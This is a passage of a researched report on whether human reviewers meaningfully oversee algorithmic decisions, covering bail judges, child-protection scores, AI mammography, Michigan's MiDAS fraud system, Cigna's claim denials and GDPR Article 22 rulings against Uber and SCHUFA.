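Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones, as people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. The type of bail may also have made little difference, since the researchers estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even a perfect judge with a perfect score could have prevented few crimes by choosing between the two types.

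### Sixty-two judges compared

The published analysis by Imai and colleagues covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection. The analysis therefore could not show how much judges differ. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. They were much more willing to release someone against its advice than to detain someone against it.

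A judge may override an algorithm because they predict behaviour differently or because they want to release more people in general. To isolate the quality of the predictions, Angelova and colleagues kept the release rate fixed. If a judge released 85 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared the rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) among those 85 with the expected rate if the court had released the 85 with the lowest risk scores.

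Some of the algorithm's 85 defendants were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. But the court's rota assigned judges to defendants more or less by chance within each shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases give a good idea of how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers extended the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everybody. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 percent, if all the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, to 98 percent, if none would have.

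With this step, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and 10 percent did better. The version of their paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. This figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9 percent of those the judges did release. The 14.7 percent estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, which is more than the gap between the two percentages.

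Judges' experience, gender, race, party, possession of a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict their performance, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to be in the better group. The better judges did not override noticeably more or less often than the rest, which supports the arithmetic showing that an override rate is a weak indicator of skill.

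The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

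These differences tended to persist. If a judge's early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was on average 0.69 points above it. The average judge had about 600 cases, but the researchers say their estimates are generally still too imprecise to show how well each judge performs. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would therefore have trouble identifying them.

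Greater public scrutiny did not solve the problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed.

The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who listen to the defendant before deciding.

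The evidence also does not show that algorithms predict better than judges everywhere. In Dane County, the score on its own did worse than the judge. This result may differ from that of Angelova and colleagues partly because the two studies compared judge and algorithm differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the algorithm's recommendations as they were, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in harshness by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate.

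### When the child protection score was wrong

Call workers at the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses public records to estimate the risk that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will report the family again. If a report has one of the highest placement scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

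A technical fault then created a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. The software sometimes read items in a family's records as zero, so the workers saw wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers were good at recognising risk that the score understated. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of cases whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgment. Among those they investigated, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and for 15 percent of the rest.

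Workers corrected overstated scores less consistently. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57 percent of those marked only because of the fault. The nine-point difference is modest, although some of the wrongly marked families may have needed a visit because of what the caller said.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were correct. The workers had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. They do not seem to have discovered the fault itself, but even without knowing about it, someone who reads the file and gives the score limited weight will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. The study cannot establish which of these conditions mattered most, because most of the errors were small and it looked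 back at past decisions.

Scepticism may have contributed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research finding that the county's call screeners had received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a game of working out how it behaved.

The racial gap was also smaller in the workers' decisions than in the tool's scores. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculated how many children the agency would have investigated under each arrangement.

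| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the tool's disparity. A more modest reading, based on the first row, is that the workers kept the tool from widening an existing gap.

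It is unclear whether the workers were more accurate than the tool. In the researchers' original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. Accuracy is also hard to define here because an investigation can lead to a child's removal from home, which is one of the outcomes the tool predicts.

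Grimon and Mills avoided much of this difficulty by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They ran a randomised trial in another American county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The teams could consult a similar tool for a random selection of families.

Children in those families had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. The teams did not simply visit more of the families with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool spared them some of the searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation and on what had changed. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible, but Grimon and Mills estimate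 that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

This is stronger evidence than the Allegheny studies because it was random which families' teams had the tool, and the hospitals recorded harm independently. It also shows that a score can be useful even when reviewers do not follow it closely.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this standard procedure or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

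According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious findings for them. A radiologist still looked at every scan, and a second radiologist read those where cancer was more likely.

Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent under the standard procedure, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer received a negative result. Radiologists also had fewer scans to read with AI. Few review arrangements have caught more errors without raising more false alarms.

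The researchers could measure missed cancers because they followed the women after screening and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial showed only that the new procedure was no worse on this measure.

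These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Radiologists would probably have found some of the remaining extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. The benefit to patients may therefore be smaller than the detection rates suggest.

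The trial tested the whole procedure, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from directing the second reading and how much from the marks on the scans. It also had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists add to the AI.

### Whether reviewers stay competent

Someone who checks an algorithm needs to be able to judge a case without it. That ability may decline if the algorithm detects most problems for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), which studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

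The study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. Late in 2021, the centres began to use AI that detects possible growths during colonoscopy, but doctors continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared only these unaided examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of them before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

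This was an observational study, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. The comparison included no centres that had gone without AI over the same months, so it can't show whether detection was falling anyway.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A few months is a short time to forget something learned over years, and they may have searched less carefully once they were used to the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues themselves refer to an effect on the doctors' behaviour. Carelessness might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

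People who start work after an algorithm arrives may never learn to assess cases without it. The Allegheny call workers had learned to assess reports without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether later recruits would correct the score's errors equally well, which they could not determine from their data. An agency could find out by having new and experienced staff regularly decide some cases before seeing the score, which would also give both groups practice.

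## What investigations found behind nominal human review

Records of thousands of decisions show how often people depart from an algorithm, but seldom how they handled a particular case. Auditors, judges and journalists can sometimes reconstruct that from computer logs, training manuals and testimony. They usually investigate because something has gone wrong, and rarely examine offices where reviewers catch the errors, so their findings can explain how human review becomes nominal but not how often this happens.

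In the cases that follow, the reviewers lacked time, information, authority, skill or an incentive to disagree, and often more than one of these.

### Michigan's fraud rules

MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within 10 days, or 14 by post, the system classified the case as deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes that the software could not determine intent.

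The often-quoted figure that 93 percent of the system's findings were wrong comes from an early review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a lower final count.

| Who made the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
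|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered because the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. One claimant faced a $28,380 penalty on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

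In the table, the error rate is about half as high for cases that went to investigators. The table includes only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so it omits any flags that investigators dismissed. Suppose the flags that reached investigators were as bad as those the software decided alone, with 850 wrong in every 1,000. For 44 percent of the remaining findings to be wrong, investigators would have had to dismiss about 730 of the 850 wrong flags (86 percent) and none of the 150 correct ones. The court's account of what employees did makes this hard to believe, so the investigators probably received a different mix of cases.

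Employees who decided a case had to apply the software's rules, which the agency called "logic trees". Under these rules, an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. In one claimant's file, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency had posted the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. She then updated her address by phone, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. The agency issued a fraud finding in January 2015, and she won a late appeal in 2017.

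In other files, employees did less. The log marked any step the software had taken by itself with the word "batch". An employee had opened three cases against one claimant, but the software decided and closed them within seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. The agency's witness still gave the opinion that an examiner had made the decisions. An employee typed in another claimant's old handwritten answers, and the software closed his cases about four hours later.

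It is unclear how the agency classified files like these when it counted its errors. In May 2017 it said that about 28,000 cases had "some level of staff involvement", but in August it counted 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. If some of the staff in these cases only opened a file or typed in an answer, the 44 percent figure is weak evidence of what a proper investigation would have achieved.

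By May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 percent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks would appear to have earned $400 in every week of the quarter. An investigator needed the employer's weekly figures to see the mistake. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new.

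The recheck was biased toward claimants. When a fraud finding was based on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often unwilling to do. Some of the reversed findings may have been correct, but this rule was fairer than the agency's earlier practice of treating a claimant's silence as proof of fraud.

Employees also had reasons not to resist the software. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". It recommended that examiners review the software's decisions, but proposed that an examiner who disagreed would have to send the case to a manager for approval. It is unclear whether the agency adopted that proposal. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the agency also laid off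 hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, and presumably lost much of their skill.

Some people inside the agency saw the problem. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes a senior official who testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, nearly two years after launch, because employees had warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

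The employees mainly lacked authority. They could tell the director that the rules were bad, but they still had to apply them to each file. More time per file would not have helped an employee who had to treat a missing answer as fraud.

The courts have not fully settled who is responsible. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a federal appeals court gave two of the agency's supervisors immunity in 2023 without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were lawful.

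### A Dutch flag without a reason

A reviewer who is free to dismiss a flag also needs to know the reason for it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to select claims for checking. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and reported that an official had to review each high-risk claim by hand but was given no information about why the model had scored it highly.

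An official who sees only "high risk" has nothing specific to check, whereas they could check a flag such as "declared income and tax records disagree" against a payslip. They can only search the whole file for faults, and may well find one, such as a missing signature, that has nothing to do with the score. Even if the file is in order, they cannot rule out that the model detected something outside it. Amnesty also found that lacking Dutch nationality could raise a family's score, and officials who didn't know this could not object to it.

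Reviewers can sometimes assess a score without knowing the reason for it. Call workers in Allegheny County recognised when scores understated risks, but they had the caller's account, which was independent of the score. A Dutch official with only a claim form and the words "high risk" was in a much weaker position because they lacked this kind of information.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. A program called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", picked out claims that did not meet certain requirements, and doctors signed the denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* repeats ProPublica's finding, based on documents, that Cigna's doctors denied more than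 300,000 requests for payment over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds per claim, all 300,000 denials would take 100 hours. Courthouse News, citing ProPublica, reports that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed.

The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too short to read a medical file, and they probably did not try. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the plaintiffs' lawyers concluded that doctors must have confirmed the denials in bulk. For example, a doctor who takes one minute to approve a list of 50 denials averages 1.2 seconds on each without looking at any patient's details.

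Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company described PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payments for common and relatively cheap tests and treatments, and said it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

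Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm makes little difference to the patient. A fixed list matching tests to diagnoses is enough to produce a denial, and the question is still whether a doctor considered the case. The argument about cost is better, because an insurer could reasonably decide that a cheap test does not justify ten minutes of a doctor's time. But it would then have to tell customers that a rule had decided their claim, and the plaintiffs say Cigna led them to expect an individual assessment.

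Axios also reports that around 80 percent of appealed denials were overturned. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be much lower. Still, the figure suggests that a closer review often changed the decision.

Six patients were suing Cigna in a federal court in California when the court issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) at the end of March. According to Courthouse News, the judge dismissed three patients' claims because Cigna said PxDx had not evaluated their cases. If Cigna is right, even patients who went to court could not tell which process had produced their denials. When Cigna filed its answer in May 2025, no judge had ruled on whether the allegations were true.

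Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge also held that none of the six had alleged enough facts to support a claim that Cigna owed them benefits, although they could amend that claim. The other three patients could continue with claims under another part of federal benefits law and under California's unfair competition law. At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible, so the 1.2-second figure was still an allegation, though it rests on company documents.

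If the allegation is true, the doctors mainly lacked time. They had the authority to approve claims and could open patient files, but nobody could have opened 60,000 files in a month.

### The Home Office's extra question

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should deal with next and what action to consider. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

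Suppose an official receives 60 recommendations in a day, considers 12 of them wrong, and needs five minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all 12 takes an hour longer than accepting everything. An official with a backlog may therefore accept recommendations they consider wrong, even if no manager has asked them to. CSG's proposal in Michigan to send every disagreement to a manager would have had a similar effect.

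Asking officials why they reject a recommendation is reasonable, since their answers can show where the tool's rules are wrong. But the Home Office learns nothing this way about recommendations that officials wrongly accept. It could also ask for a short reason for each acceptance, or for a random sample of them, although busy officials might soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

The Home Office disputes that its officials are under pressure to accept recommendations. Its account appears in a *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the notice, the Home Office has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. An accepted recommendation also has no effect until a member of staff enters it in the main casework system. This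 second step could be a safeguard if someone reconsiders the case at that point, but it could also be mere data entry.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool is for. Privacy International says that training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. The Home Office says that IPIC only helps to prioritise cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's account, but the ruling was about whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, not how carefully officials check recommendations.

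Lawyers for affected migrants, who have seen some of the results, said in a statement accompanying Privacy International's complaint to the regulator that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The form does not ask for reasons, so their absence does not prove that the officials failed to think. The officials also lack an incentive to disagree when the tool is wrong. Neither side has produced an error rate, so the case is evidence that the design discourages disagreement, but not that the decisions were wrong.

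### Employers who thought they were deciding

Many employers use software that scores job applicants on how well they suit a role. In a 2026 ICO report on how employers use these tools, most employers said that the software only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went on to the next stage. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes from the evidence that the employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

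In the chapter's case study, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. But the manager starts with the green candidates, perhaps looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. So the manager makes a decision about the green candidates but rejects the red ones on the score alone.

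This manager has the authority to choose anyone, and the information is on the screen. Managers have little time for each application when there are many, but their incentives probably matter just as much. A manager who finds the five people they need to interview among the green candidates has finished the job. If a red candidate would have been better than all five, nobody will find out that the score was wrong. Training does not change this. An employer could at least detect the problem by recording how long managers keep each application open and comparing the times for red and green candidates.

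The employers seem to have been sincere when they said that a person made each choice, and this was largely true for the candidates they went on to meet. The same mistake could affect surveys that ask organisations about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the likely effects of new guidance, cites research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, and only 2 percent said that they have no oversight.

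The assessment also cites a 2024 survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making automated decisions. It infers that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Given the recruitment findings, it seems at least as likely that some businesses count a glance as human involvement. In a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment workers by the background-checking company Zinc, 37 percent reported automating rejections entirely.

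Unlike the other cases, the ICO's findings did not come out of a scandal over particular decisions, so they are a somewhat better hint that nominal review is common, at least in hiring. They don't give a rate for employers in general.

### How a role becomes nominal

The cases differ in what the reviewer lacked and in how much anyone knows about the resulting errors.

| Case | How the role became nominal | Mainly missing | Evidence of errors |
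|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Employees applied the software's rules, or opened files that it then decided | Authority | 44% of fraud findings that had gone to an investigator reversed |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials checked claims without knowing why the model had flagged them | Information | A discriminatory model, but no error rate for the officials' checks |
| Cigna | Doctors allegedly signed denials in bulk | Time | About 80% of appealed denials reportedly overturned |
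| Home Office | Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance | Incentive | No error rate |
| UK employers | Managers only glanced at candidates with low scores | Time and incentive | No error rate, since nobody follows up rejected candidates |

Human review often lacks several of the elements that would make it meaningful. Poland's employment advisers, for example, were overworked and sometimes forbidden to override the algorithm. In such an office, hiring more advisers so that they had time to look at each file would achieve little unless the ban were also lifted, and vice versa. Reformers therefore need to identify every obstacle reviewers face, since the most visible one may not be the only one.

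Lack of skill is not the main problem in any of the five cases, although Michigan laid off many of its experienced investigators. This probably reflects what investigations can detect more than how skilled the reviewers were. Logs record decisions that took two seconds, training manuals show whether reviewers had to justify some decisions more than others, and employees can testify about rules they had to follow. But when a reviewer studies a file for half an hour, the log doesn't show whether the conclusion was right.

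Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. The researchers had to compare the outcomes of many cases to find this, because no manual or log would have shown it.

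## How courts and regulators decide whether a human was involved

A court examining a human review seldom has hundreds of outcomes to compare. It may have one dismissed driver's case and the documents the company produces. Under European data protection law, the court must decide whether a person took a real part in the decision, or so small a part that the decision legally counts as fully automated. This is a narrower question than whether the reviewer was any good.

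### Article 22 and the way around it

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this works as a prohibition with exceptions. In *The Ola & Uber judgments*, Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain that an organisation may still take such a decision if the person has consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

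These rules apply only to *solely automated decisions*. If the benefits office's software stops a payment by itself, the office needs one of the exceptions. If a caseworker takes a meaningful part in the decision, the office needs no exception and owes the claimant none of the special safeguards. The rest of data protection law and any ordinary right of appeal still apply.

This gives organisations a reason to add a human reviewer, and to choose the cheapest one who meets the requirement. A caseworker who spends two minutes on each flag can review 400 in about 13 hours. Explaining the software to 400 claimants and hearing their objections would take far longer.

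The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result. They also require the reviewer to have authority and competence and to consider all the relevant data.

A job description can establish a reviewer's authority, and a training record is at least some evidence of competence, but influence is harder to prove. In Poland, some managers forbade overrides by employment advisers, and a regulator would not have learned this from the advisers' job descriptions alone.

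### Uber's risk team

The best-known dispute over influence began with drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and they wanted to know how its software had reached that conclusion. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against them. Uber had explained that its software only signalled possible fraud and that an "Operational Risk team" made the decision. According to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers did not contest this explanation, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore accepted that people had made the decision, without examining what the team had done.

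The following month, Gellert and colleagues wrote that this part of the case was clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the arrangement that Uber defended on appeal. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of the risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts and circumstances beyond the software's information. On paper, this comes close to what the 2018 guidelines require.

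The court nevertheless found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, adds that the team worked in Kraków and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had based a decision on a conversation with a temporarily blocked driver. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers where one member advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

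In effect, a company that relies on human reviewers has to show what they did, which is sensible because the company has the logs and the driver does not. But the court found only that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team had considered the files and reached the right conclusions. A company with better records might have won even if its reviewers were no more careful.

The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed this, and the court found it enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than a protocol because it can give the company information the software lacked. But nobody established whether the interviewer had listened or whether the accusation was true.

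The driver had received a fairer procedure than the other three and so, oddly, had a weaker right to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions. An algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and the people affected then have the same interest in knowing how the algorithm worked. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated.

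The court held that the drivers who won were entitled to information, at an aggregated level, on the factors behind a decision and their weight, and that they had to be able to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court answered that the companies could protect their secrets without withholding everything.

The appeal court also took a wider view of which automated processes mattered. The district court had found that matching passengers with drivers did not affect the drivers significantly enough, and ordered an explanation only of Ola's automatic penalties and deductions. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the list of automated decisions on the two platforms after the appeal included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores, as well as closing accounts.

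### When a score counts as the decision

In the Uber case, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, but in credit scoring they usually don't. The German agency SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

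If that were right, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA understood the score but had not made the decision, and the lender that had made it, perhaps through an employee, did not know how the score worked.

Biber notes that the case was the first on Article 22 to reach the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges wanted to prevent the gap in protection that would arise if the rule covered only the lender's final decision.

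Under SCHUFA, whether a decision is solely automated depends on how much the score determined the outcome, rather than on what the reviewer could do. A score can count as a solely automated decision if the bank nearly always follows it, even if the bank employee has full authority to approve the loan and excellent training. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by buying the score from one company and having a person at another sign the letter.

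The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its employees may confirm the scores without reading the files, or they may study every file and find that the score was nearly always right. The rate of agreement is the same either way, so it cannot show whether employees studied the files, and SCHUFA's scores could count as decisions in both cases. That may be a good result for the applicant, because even a diligent employee cannot explain a formula that the bank has never seen.

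PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several cases in which regulators and national courts have since applied Article 22 to other uses of credit scores. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the article. Two months later, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

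### The fine of €824.99 million

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, the second-largest yet under the GDPR. The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

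Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and passenger ratings. It suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, such as a needless detour to raise the fare. Low ratings could lead to temporary or permanent suspension. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these counted as automated decisions because there was a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch Data Protection Authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. According to *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), the authority accepts that Uber has since stopped the violations.

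Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and calls the fine disproportionate, Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says that few drivers were affected, and that 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 percent.

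Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* reports, citing the Dutch authority, that Uber has filed an appeal. The appeal may depend partly on a factual dispute. Uber says that people reviewed every permanent deactivation, while the authority says that software alone made some of them. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right when the fine was announced because, as Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) points out, the authority had not yet published its full decision.

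Some of Uber's defence would not help even if true. A driver who disputes a suspension has already lost income, and a later review does not make the original decision less automated. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first.

The fine is less informative about how much human involvement is enough than its size suggests, because the authority found no review and so did not have to judge the quality of one. The fine also concerned different decisions from the 2023 ruling, which dealt with permanent deactivations for fraud, for which Uber could at least point to a team in Kraków. A company that wanted to avoid such a fine might conclude that it needs careful reviewers, or that any reviewers will do. The 2023 ruling is a better guide to the risk of hiring reviewers who do nothing.

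### The British definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The word "meaningful" is now in the British statute, while in the EU it comes from guidelines.

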